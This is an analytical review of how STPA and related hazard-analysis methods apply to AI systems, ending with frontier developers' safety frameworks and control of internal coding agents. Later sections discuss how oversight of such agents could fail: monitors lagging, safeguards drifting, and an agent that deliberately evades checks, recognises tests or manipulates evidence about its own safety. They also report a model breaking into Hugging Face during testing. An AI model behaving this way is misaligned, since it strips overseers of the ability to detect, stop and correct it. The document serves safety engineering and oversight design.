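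The control structure has the police on one side and the developers on the other, both above the recognition algorithm. The development team is a controller, its decisions are control actions, and its work has three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and deploying and monitoring it. Analysts can then ask the usual STPA questions about decisions that engineers might consider purely technical. For instance, one control action is to define measures of success that include social and ethical effects. If the developers don't do this, investigators may trust a match too much and get a warrant for the wrong person.

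The approach also exposed decisions that are risky either way, such as whether to update the database. Without updates, its photos become out of date as people age, but updates may introduce photos that are mislabelled or have been tampered with. An engineer would have to separate these cases by context, for example by allowing updates only from vetted sources.

Because the team concentrated on developers, all 32 unsafe control actions concern development, deployment and monitoring, and none concerns an officer's decision to seek a warrant. The team did not analyse the command that leads most directly to "wrongful warrant issuance", the first hazard on the list.

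Jatho and colleagues also illustrate how a small error rate adds up. If police used a system with 99.9% accuracy on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify 5,400 of them on average. Police don't search for every adult, so this is an upper bound. The FBI received almost 9,000 search requests a month between December 2017 and April 2019, and the same error rate would produce about nine mistakes a month. These mistakes could matter a great deal to the people involved, but calculating their number doesn't require STPA, and the team acknowledges that these kinds of failure are well known.

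Neither study produced written requirements or tests. The team describes its completed tables as "scaffolding" for developers who want to write requirements. No developer or police force took part, so nobody involved could have adopted a requirement.

### Sepsis, insulin and images

Rismani and colleagues had more contact with developers in their 2024 study, which covered three systems. The first, under development in the Netherlands, uses linear regression (a simple formula that adds up weighted measurements) to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis before they would suspect it. The analysts met its developer and data scientist once and relied mainly on a published article. The second is a Canadian project in which a program learns by trial and reward how much insulin a diabetic patient needs, and gives it without a person approving each dose. The analysts met monthly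 with two researchers, one of whom had developed such algorithms. The third covers programs that generate images from text, which film-makers use to sketch out scenes. The analysts spoke to 15 artists and to eight people who develop or evaluate these models.

The researchers drew three boundaries for each of the three systems, giving nine control diagrams. They concluded that the main ideas of STPA carried over with a few adaptations, mostly concerning losses and hazards. The losses familiar from aviation were too narrow, so they recommended also using published lists of harms from algorithms, the industry's regulations, and consultation with affected communities. They ended up with three kinds of loss, which for the sepsis warning include a baby's death (safety), wasted time (performance) and a breach of the patient's privacy (social harm).

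Drawing the diagrams also raised the question of whether the person or the program is in control, which a policy on human oversight can easily miss. If a hospital lets doctors ignore the sepsis warning, the doctor is the controller and the warning is feedback. But if the hospital requires doctors to act on the warning, the program controls the doctor, even though the software is identical. It would then be misleading to count the doctor as an independent check on the program.

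One unsafe control action the analysts identified shows how STPA can uncover a statistical mistake. The data team might train the sepsis model on measurements that reflect a doctor's suspicion, such as whether someone has ordered a particular blood test. The model would do well on past records, but in the ward its warning would arrive after the doctor had already suspected sepsis. The analysts found this by asking how people could choose data badly, and did not need to inspect the model.

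Missing feedback between teams was a recurring cause in the loss scenarios. One group collects a dataset, another later builds a model with it, and nobody tells the first group what went wrong.

Analysts have not settled where a learned model belongs in such a diagram. Jatho and colleagues dealt with this by analysing the developers' decisions. In an example from their study of welfare decisions, de Troya and colleagues treat a model error as a worst-case outside condition, like the wind at the chemical plant. The first approach leads mainly to requirements on developers, and the second to requirements on the people who use the model, who must be able to prevent a loss even when it is wrong. A team that can influence both groups probably needs both approaches.

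### What PHASE adds

Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), for people with no training in system safety. It suggests boundaries a team could draw, gives examples of hazards, and includes a worked case. They claim that it helps analysts look at the whole system, take account of social causes of harm, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards as the system changes.

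Ordinary STPA already offers most of this, and PHASE mainly adds help with applying it to AI. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their comments led to clearer wording, but the trial doesn't show whether beginners find more hazards with PHASE than with the original handbook or an hour of unstructured discussion. The team did not follow a system through a series of changes, so the claim about watching for new hazards rests on an argument that the diagrams can record such changes.

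The study also describes types of unsafe control action and loss scenario but does not develop them into tested requirements. None of the three systems is an agent that plans its own actions. Rismani and colleagues warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design.

### Two methods on the same product

The image generator case had already appeared in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), with the same six losses, eight interviews and 15 artists, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The earlier paper is more useful for comparing methods, because its lead author carried out both an FMEA and an STPA at three stages and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

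| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product to make a video | 11 | 9 |

The totals are equal, at 47 each, but this means little because an analyst can split one failure into three or merge three into one. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. Artists from those groups might then be unable to generate the images they want. Only the STPA identified the possibility that the team responsible for ethics and safety would send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. It also showed that the product team got no feedback from the filter that checks finished images.

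The difference partly reflects how the analyst set up the FMEA. For the training data, she listed six filtering steps from a public document about Google's Parti model, and communication between teams was not one of them. If she had added "send the requirements" as a step, she would probably have found that they might arrive late. As with HAZOP, STPA's advantage is that its diagram makes analysts include the teams. She also did both analyses from the same interviews, so ideas from one could have carried over into the other.

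The paper describes some of its findings as new, including the one about the language filter, based on a comparison with published research. That comparison can show that nobody had written about a problem, but not that the problem occurs. Someone with access to the filter could check fairly easily whether it has the problem by running it on a sample of recent slang. The paper presents its analyses as a proof of concept. It includes safety requirements among the results of the STPA but reports no test of a product against them.

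### Analysing a tool from the inside

Analysts who work for the organisation that uses a system can learn things about it that aren't in any manual. In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a tool at their own employer, the Aerospace Corporation, which works on space programmes. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone from managers' weekly reports on their customers' projects, and another flags problems that look similar across several customers. A person then reviews the flagged problems as possible risks to the whole industry.

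One hazard they identified is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. A better language model would not help, since it can't find a problem nobody has written down. The constraint for this hazard is that the reporting guidance must emphasise negative news, and the corporate chief engineer's office is responsible for it. Another hazard is too many false alarms, so a second constraint requires developers to limit the false positive rate when they tune the model.

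Crombie and Byrne matched each hazard with a constraint and something to enforce it, and proposed over 100 mitigations. They came closer to a set of requirements than the outside studies did. But their constraint on false alarms lacks a number, so a tester could not yet use it.

In a more recent example, the builders of an AI tool for hazard analysis applied STPA to the tool itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards include the tool failing to log a call to the model and emailing a report with unresolved errors. Each hazard leads to a constraint, and constraints like these are easy to check. For example, a tester can plant an error in a report and see whether the tool still sends it.

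### More hazards than anyone can use

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to speed up an analysis of a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They based it on AllTrails, a public product, and worked from outside the company. With the model's help, they listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

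One of the 50 hazards was that the assistant could recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of it without the analysis. The three hazards they chose to design controls for were poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They left out the trail hazard, although users would probably tolerate an impersonal recommendation more readily than a dangerous one.

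The list also contains some of the errors that Leveson and Thomas warn about. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, which leaves the team little choice but to build a dashboard. One suggested control was to connect users' social media accounts to improve personalisation, which could create a privacy problem. The later steps, however, revealed a weakness in the team's own design, since nothing ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard or keep paying attention after too many alerts. None of the controls was implemented.

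A language model can therefore do much of the work of listing hazards, but people still have to decide which ones matter. That may well be harder with 1,159 candidates than with ten.

### From a requirement to a rule an agent cannot break

Two of the same researchers made more progress in later work on an AI agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that manages a calendar and can read events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague to explain why, mentioning the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

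The team started from what the people involved value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees want to hear about changes in time, so another loss is a late notice. The team wrote two requirements based on these losses. Notification emails may include only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly notify all other attendees when it changes an event.

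"Private" and "promptly" are too vague for a program to enforce, so they wrote two more exact specifications:

- Event details are private to people who are not attending, and so is anything derived from them. An email must contain nothing that is private from its recipient.
- Each change to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

The first specification limits where information can go, and the second limits the order of actions. The team wants separate software to enforce both by checking every tool call before it runs, so that safety does not depend on the language model following instructions. The software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and ask the user about doubtful ones.

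The agent has to read the calendar to find conflicts, and the second specification then requires it to send emails. A rule against sending email after reading the calendar would protect privacy but violate that specification. The team instead suggests hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, using approved templates, or asking the user to confirm. Each option gives up some convenience or certainty.

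To test the idea, they built a formal model of the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language whose software searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and ordinary tasks such as rescheduling a meeting remained possible. This is stronger evidence than a test on sample conversations because it covers every sequence within the limit. However, the result applies only to the formal model, and the team had not yet enforced the rules on a real agent. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a tool marks the medical appointment as public, the rules will allow the email.

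STPA was only partly responsible for this result. The team went from losses to unsafe behaviour to requirements without describing a control structure or working through the four types of unsafe control action. The precision came from formal methods, which need a clear requirement to start from. The team limits its approach to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for an agent that might do anything.

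Amazon is working on something similar for mobile robots. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) uses STPA to design a safety supervisor that operates while the robot is running. He argues that older machine safety standards assume designers have fully specified a robot's behaviour in advance, which they cannot do for a robot that uses AI. In March 2026 the framework was still a proposal under development.

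### A warning that would almost always appear

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) studied programs that help doctors diagnose disease. They excluded faults in the data and the algorithm to concentrate on how doctors use the results. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, and derived six guidelines for designing the doctor's screen. They then built a prototype of the screen.

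Some of their constraints are hard to check, such as one that doctors must not rely too heavily on the program. But they found a way to measure whether two explanations of a diagnosis agree. Their program can use two different methods to highlight the parts of an image that influenced its diagnosis. If the methods highlight different areas, the explanation may be unreliable and the doctor should look more carefully. They measure agreement by dividing the area that both methods highlight by the area that either highlights, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. They treat 0.4 or less as a sign of possible risk.

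On 40 images of skin lesions, the average agreement was 0.13. The scores varied so little that the great majority must have been below the 0.4 threshold. A warning based on this threshold would therefore appear for nearly every patient, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it. The paper's example of low agreement scored 0.363, almost three times the average. A second measure, which compares medical concepts instead of areas of the image, averaged 0.70 and would trigger far fewer warnings.

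A hospital would need to know whether disagreement predicts wrong diagnoses before it relied on either measure. Hagiwara and colleagues inspected the images with low agreement and found that many were ambiguous or complex, which is encouraging but does not test whether disagreement predicts errors. They have not yet tried the prototype with doctors.

### A shuttle bus in simulation

*Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) went further than the other studies. It combined HAZOP with STPA to analyze WATonoBus, a slow self-driving shuttle on the University of Waterloo campus in Canada with a person on board for emergencies, and used the results to generate tests.

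They first applied guide words to the bus's five main modules and found 35 malfunctions. For the object detection system, for example, "less than intended" could mean that it locates a pedestrian less accurately. They then used these malfunctions to describe numerically the context in which a control action is unsafe. They could state the detection error in metres and increase it until the bus failed, instead of writing that the bus drives on when detection is poor.

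For each of three driving tasks, a program listed combinations of vehicles, pedestrians and positions. It then ran each combination 100 times in simulation with different speeds, timings and detection errors.

| Task | Simulated runs | Runs with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane at a pedestrian crossing | 1,200 | 133 (11%) |
| Passing a T-junction | 307,200 | 82,443 (27%) |
| Pulling over at a bus stop | 51,200 | 18,895 (37%) |

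These percentages are not crash rates, because the tests deliberately favoured difficult cases and an error could simply mean that other vehicles had filled the bus stop. The tests were more useful for showing how far the bus could misjudge the distance to an object before it became unreliable, which was 0.47 metres at the crossing and 0.41 metres at the junction. An engineer can turn the stricter figure into a requirement on the detection system, and trace it back through the unsafe control action to a collision.

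Sun and colleagues consider combinations that pass "statistically 99.7% safe", which is too strong a claim. By the calculation used for the bank's agent, passing all 100 runs supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%. To support a limit of 0.3%, a combination would have to pass all of about 1,000 runs.

The tests also revealed a problem that the engineers had missed in the STPA. If other vehicles at the junction were in certain positions, the bus could get stuck in the middle. The engineers had already listed "go" as one of the bus's control actions, so they might have found this problem by asking what happens if that command isn't given when the bus is halfway across.

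## Applying the method to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, cannot list everything people will use their models for, whereas the engineers of the Waterloo shuttle could list its driving tasks before they tested it. These developers also write many of the policies that their engineers have to meet, because laws such as California's SB 53 require them to publish a safety framework but let them decide most of its contents.

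### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) is the company's framework for catastrophic risks. It requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if the company determines that a model its staff already use internally could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, either because the model might sabotage important work or because it could automate AI research.

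In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing needed.

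Google DeepMind sets stricter security requirements for more capable models and states that its practices protect against both outsiders and insiders, according to Carlucci and colleagues' summary of version 3.1 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Commitment | Actor | Threshold | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish an analysis of a riskier internal model | The company, with one officer responsible for the policy | "Significantly" greater risk | 30 days after the company decides that the model meets the threshold | An outside review about once a year |
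| OpenAI: detect worrying activity during training | The company | Any model at least as capable as Sol | 30 minutes to raise an alert, as a target | None reported |
| Google DeepMind: match security to capability | The company | A series of capability levels | None in the summary | None in the summary |

Anthropic's 30-day period for publishing an analysis begins only once the company has made its decision. The policy sets no deadline for deciding, so Anthropic could take three months to decide, publish 30 days later and still comply. The outside reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its judgements were right, so they could confirm that an analysis came out on time without asking whether it should have come out months earlier.

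Replacing "significantly" with a number would help, but such numbers are hard to find. Anthropic has tried to define a threshold for when AI can automate AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because of automated research. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

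OpenAI's rule depends on someone estimating how capable a model is. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A similar mistake could wrongly exempt a future model from the rule. The rule also covers raising the alert but not responding to it, so an engineer would still need to know who must act and how soon. Outsiders can't be sure who carries out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

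OpenAI's framework also sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers still have to decide how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards.

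The companies can be more exact. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, meaning ways round a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and had a target date of 1 January 2027. To check whether it had met the goal, Anthropic would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October. This is close to a proper requirement, although Anthropic judged its own success. The goal is one of the company's most testable promises but also one of its least binding, because Anthropic classes its roadmap goals as public goals rather than hard commitments.

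Anthropic's central commitment has become harder to test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, which was almost a system constraint. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term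 Benefit Trust, must also approve it.

### Is the published plan complete?

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examined frameworks as a whole, taking as their example a developer that lets AI coding agents work on its own software. These agents may change the code the company uses to train, test or monitor later models. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, people can lose control of an agent that has no hostile aims just by acting too slowly.

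The team did not estimate the probability of losing control of AI, because analysts have no agreed list of the steps that would lead to it and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. Instead, it used public documents to describe a generic developer and assumed a reasonable set of safeguards: tight security around the models, automated monitoring with some human review, human approval of code changes, restricted environments for at least some agents, and channels for reporting problems. It then applied three methods to find what could still go wrong.

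Fleming developed STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) in a 2015 MIT thesis as a way to check a plan before the system is built. Engineers start from a *concept of operations*, a document that describes who will run the system, what they may do and what they will know. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers' actions are compatible, and they record any gaps in the plan as findings.

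AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so the team wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. It turned this into a model with 15 controllers (five AI systems, four pieces of security infrastructure, and six human roles) and 21 rows, each describing one control action. Four of the rows show the contrast between well-specified and poorly specified parts:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
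|---|---|---|
| Human code reviewer | Approves or rejects a change to shared code | The change, an AI reviewer's comments, test results |
| Executive safety officer | Allows temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | None stated |
| Nobody named | Pauses, restricts or reroutes use of a model when confidence in it drops | None stated |
| Nobody named | Reports safety incidents to the regulator | The incident itself |

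The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents describe access controls, monitoring and code review in fair detail, and most gaps there concern numbers, such as whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for an agent that works very fast. The documents give much less detail about who sets the rules. Two control actions besides those in the table had no one named to carry them out. One was deciding what internal resources a model may use and keeping that decision up to date. The other was assessing the catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires.

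The documents describe software that lets an agent run commands on an approved list and sends the rest to a person for approval. They don't specify who writes the list. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so they may never notice that fifty small additions have together made the list useless.

The paper also finds that the safety officer can allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but that the documents name nobody with the matching power to cut back a model already in use. Another row of the paper's own table partly contradicts this, because it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The gap is therefore narrower than the paper suggests. The documents don't name a person who can quickly halt the use of a model when confidence in it drops.

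Developers do cut back in practice. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and put its largest training run on hold. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These pauses show that someone at each company has the authority to order one, but an engineer can't tell from them what would trigger the next. A pause on public release also does not by itself limit what staff use internally.

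Because the study models a composite developer, a gap it finds may not exist at any given company. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, so the company names people for most of the risk assessment. It covers its SB 53 duties in separate documents. Each of the 50 gaps is best read as a question to put to a particular developer.

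In STECA's second pass, the team compared its requirements with research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. A regulator can use the "unknown" requirements to identify what the developer would have to disclose before outsiders could judge them. The paper doesn't say how many requirements fell into each category, so readers can't tell how many of the gaps this evidence filled.

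### Can anyone stop the agent in time?

For the STPA, the team drew a simpler structure with three controllers. A safety and security oversight team is at the top, a software engineer is below it, and the coding agent is below the engineer and controls the company's codebase. The team listed eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. One of the hazards, H-6, is that the agent works faster than the people and software overseeing it can detect a problem and step in. In simpler words than the paper's, the constraints are:

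- First level: for any action that affects safety, the overseers must be able to detect a problem and intervene before the agent gets too far.
- Second level: if the agent outpaces them, the system must detect this and either slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

Carlucci and colleagues add a third level for when losses have already happened. The company must then stop the agent, audit everything it did while oversight was lagging, repair the harm, and change the design before restarting the agent.

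The first-level constraint needs more work before anyone can test it. The paper requires the overseers' delay to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. An engineer could compare two times instead:

time to raise an alert + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the agent's action does harm

OpenAI has published figures for two of these. It aims for an alert within 30 minutes and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Neither figure includes the time someone takes to decide. Suppose a company had the same two limits for its coding agents, and the person on call needed 20 minutes to read the alert and decide. The agent would stop after about 51 minutes, and a faster stop button would cut that by at most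 35 seconds. If the agent could get a change into shared code within 15 minutes, the stop would come too late even if everyone met their targets.

The second-level constraint suggests a better requirement: "The code-merging software shall hold each change written by an agent until the monitor has scored it." A tester can check this by submitting a change while the monitor is switched off. However, every change may wait half an hour, including the great majority with nothing wrong, so managers would have to accept slower work.

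The team also looked for reasons an order to stop the agent could come too late. The alert may sit in a queue, or the company's procedure may require several approvals. The person who should give the order may expect a colleague to do it, or may know it is needed but fear being blamed for halting important work. A language model generated about 250 candidate scenarios, which the team checked. A separate instance of the model grouped them into about 30 types.

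The control structure in this part of the study stops at the oversight team, with the obvious omission of any executives or regulator above it. As a result, none of the seven control actions is a decision to deploy a model or restrict its use, although STECA found the most worrying gaps in those decisions. Another of the team's constraints requires the company to restrict a model when its safeguards fall behind its abilities, but nobody in the diagram clearly has that job. The team ran its methods in parallel but recommends that others run STECA first. Doing so here would probably have brought the missing controllers into the STPA.

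### How ordinary work wears safeguards down

Even a well-designed set of controls can weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Analysts can look for this using FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. They describe a system as a set of activities, called functions, and record up to six things about each: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it, and what limits its timing. The output of one function often feeds into another. Analysts then ask what happens if several functions vary at once, each within limits considered acceptable.

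In the study, the main functions are developing software with the agent, doing the work assigned to the agent, reviewing and merging its code, and monitoring what it did. A fifth function sets the rules for the other four. The safety team and company leaders decide what the agent may access, how carefully reviewers must check its code, and when the monitor should raise an alert. If they become more relaxed, all four functions change in the same direction.

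Several safeguards can weaken together over time, which Carlucci and colleagues call *correlated control drift*. Over several months, a developer gets an exception to an access rule because a project is urgent, and nobody withdraws it. The monitoring team removes a rule that has never caught anything. The number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same, as happened with the bank's frozen accounts. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressures: people want to work faster, are tired of false alarms, and have come to trust the agent.

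When several safeguards drift at once, the combined risk can rise much faster than the failure rate of any one of them. Suppose four safeguards each miss one faulty change in ten, for unrelated reasons, so that one in 10,000 gets past all four. If each drifts until it misses two in ten, 16 in 10,000 get through. Each team would see its own miss rate double, but the company's would rise sixteenfold. The increase could be even larger, since safeguards that drift for the same reasons may also start missing the same faults.

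The team used FRAM to identify three other patterns. When the company replaces the model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitor is still calibrated to the old model. As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, their mistakes can become part of the standard by which reviewers judge later work. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation together with its code, and may check whether the code does what the explanation describes instead of whether it should do that at all. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could make this mistake. The team dropped two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality problems.

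Drift is hard to find in a written framework because the document stays the same while practice changes. The team therefore wants developers to regularly report figures such as how much agent activity the monitor covers, the time from alert to intervention, the number of code changes per reviewer, and the age of exceptions. Engineers could also address the causes directly, through requirements that each have an actor and a check. To stop old exceptions from piling up unnoticed, the access software could cancel every exception after 90 days unless a named manager renews it. The monitoring team could also be required to measure its detection rate again before a new model gets access to shared code.

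### What public documents can support

The analysis relies entirely on public documents, which matters most for FRAM because analysts are supposed to base it on watching people work. The researchers could only model how the companies describe the work, so the drift they describe is plausible but unconfirmed. Only the developers have the records that would show whether exceptions are piling up.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Some of their entries are debatable. For example, they list stopping a model that is working normally as an unsafe control action and link it to hazards including a mismatch between the model's abilities and its safeguards, but it is hard to see how stopping a model creates that mismatch.

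The team also declined to rank its hazards or patterns, because severity and likelihood figures based on public documents would look more precise than they were. This is honest, but it doesn't help a safety manager who can fund only three improvements choose which ones.

The Hugging Face incident came to light within weeks of the study and fits one of its hazards well, since OpenAI's safeguards did not match what the model could do. This only weakly supports the method, because that hazard is broad enough to fit almost any incident in which a model does something its developer did not expect. It would be more convincing if analysts identified the missing monitoring in advance, but they would need access to the company to do so.

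Some outsiders now have such access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have employee-like access, a step the White House accord also encourages. Carlucci and colleagues propose a compatible arrangement in which the public sees summary figures and a designated auditor sees the full data in confidence. An evaluator who can see the age of every exception could tell whether drift is happening. As with the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, someone with the power to restrict the model would still have to act on the findings.

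### Do methods from aviation suit these systems?

Critics can reasonably doubt whether methods that work for airliners will work for frontier models. An airliner has a defined job, a design that engineers freeze after certification, and no aims of its own. A frontier model can do almost any task that involves a computer, its developer replaces it every few months, and it might act strategically against the people who control it.

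Carlucci and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty with general-purpose models by choosing one use, an agent that works on code inside a single company. Engineers there can list which parts of the codebase the agent may change and which commands it may run. One of the team's constraints requires such limits by forbidding tasks outside a defined range for which the company has validated the model. Nobody could define such a range for a public assistant that answers questions on any subject. Engineers could analyse that assistant's most dangerous uses one at a time, but they would first have to identify them.

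Rapid change is a bigger problem for the evidence than for the control structure. When a company swaps one coding agent for another, the reviewer still approves changes and the monitor still raises alerts, so most of the diagram stays the same, but the test results no longer apply. The policies change quickly too. The study used version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, and the company had issued three revisions by the end of May and a fourth in July. An engineer who traces a requirement to such a policy has to record the version, and someone has to reopen the analysis when the wording changes.

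The most serious part of the objection is that an AI system might behave strategically. Defenders of STPA can reply that the method already allows for systems that make their own decisions. In the study, the coding agent is a controller with its own process model of the task and the code. Without deciding whether the agent has motives, analysts can ask the usual questions about it, such as whether it might understand its task more broadly than the engineer intended or go on writing code after someone has cancelled the job.

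Some of the resulting constraints are useful whatever the agent is trying to do. For example, human overseers must be able to see monitoring data that no automated system has filtered, and the company must set its safety tests and criteria independently of the model it is testing. Without these constraints, an agent could mislead its overseers through either deception or an honest mistake.

The reply leaves much unanswered, because including a process model in the diagram does not tell analysts what it contains. Engineers know a braking computer's process model because they designed it, but analysts have to infer a coding agent's from its behaviour because nobody designed it. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

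A list of loss scenarios also gives less protection against an opponent than against accidents, because an accident reaches a gap in the safeguards by chance, whereas an agent working against them could look for one. FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues state that an agent that deliberately adapted to its safeguards would violate this assumption. The estimate that one fault in 10,000 gets past all four safeguards also holds only if faults arrive at random, and an agent planning to evade the safeguards would choose a fault that gets past them all.

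Finally, the diagram puts people above the agent, but those people may rely on the agent's work. The agent may write the tests they use to judge the next model, or summarise the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review of the company's risk assessment by its model Claude. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but the company could not count it as independent. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence.

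Engineers need evidence about the model itself as well as a diagram of the control structure, as with the hidden backdoor in a face recognition model. The August report argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The diagram can show which safeguards depend on the claim about covert capabilities and who must act if it is false.

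## How well the method works and what it costs

There is fairly good evidence from aviation that STPA finds hazards other methods miss. Researchers have hardly measured whether two teams using it would get the same results, and the evidence that the requirements it produces prevent harm consists mainly of companies' own accounts.

Leveson is far more confident in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*. She writes in her slides that hundreds of comparisons with traditional methods all favoured STPA, and that it needed "orders of magnitude fewer" resources in every comparison that measured them. Such one-sided results are a reason to look closely at who ran the comparisons and how.

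### A controlled experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students, who did not know the researchers' hypotheses, had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis. Each group wrote a joint list of safety requirements for the software.

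| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the proportion of right answers found. But they had no list of right answers, so they divided each method's requirements by the total from all three methods. The unrounded shares add up to exactly 1, which would happen if they counted duplicates separately or if no two methods produced the same requirement. The second explanation is unlikely for a train door. The measure therefore shows that the STPA groups wrote the longest lists, but not that they found more of the real hazards.

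Counting the types covered, such as missing inputs and wrong outputs, is a better measure because splitting one requirement into two does not raise the count. By this measure, STPA leads FMEA by only 7 percentage points. The researchers took some of the types from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA in this experiment, which contradicts Leveson's claim about resources. The STPA groups did list about 10% more requirements per minute, and they may have had more to add, since they used almost all of the two hours. STPA could still save time on a large project, where the alternative is a much heavier certification process, but three small exercises are too few to test this.

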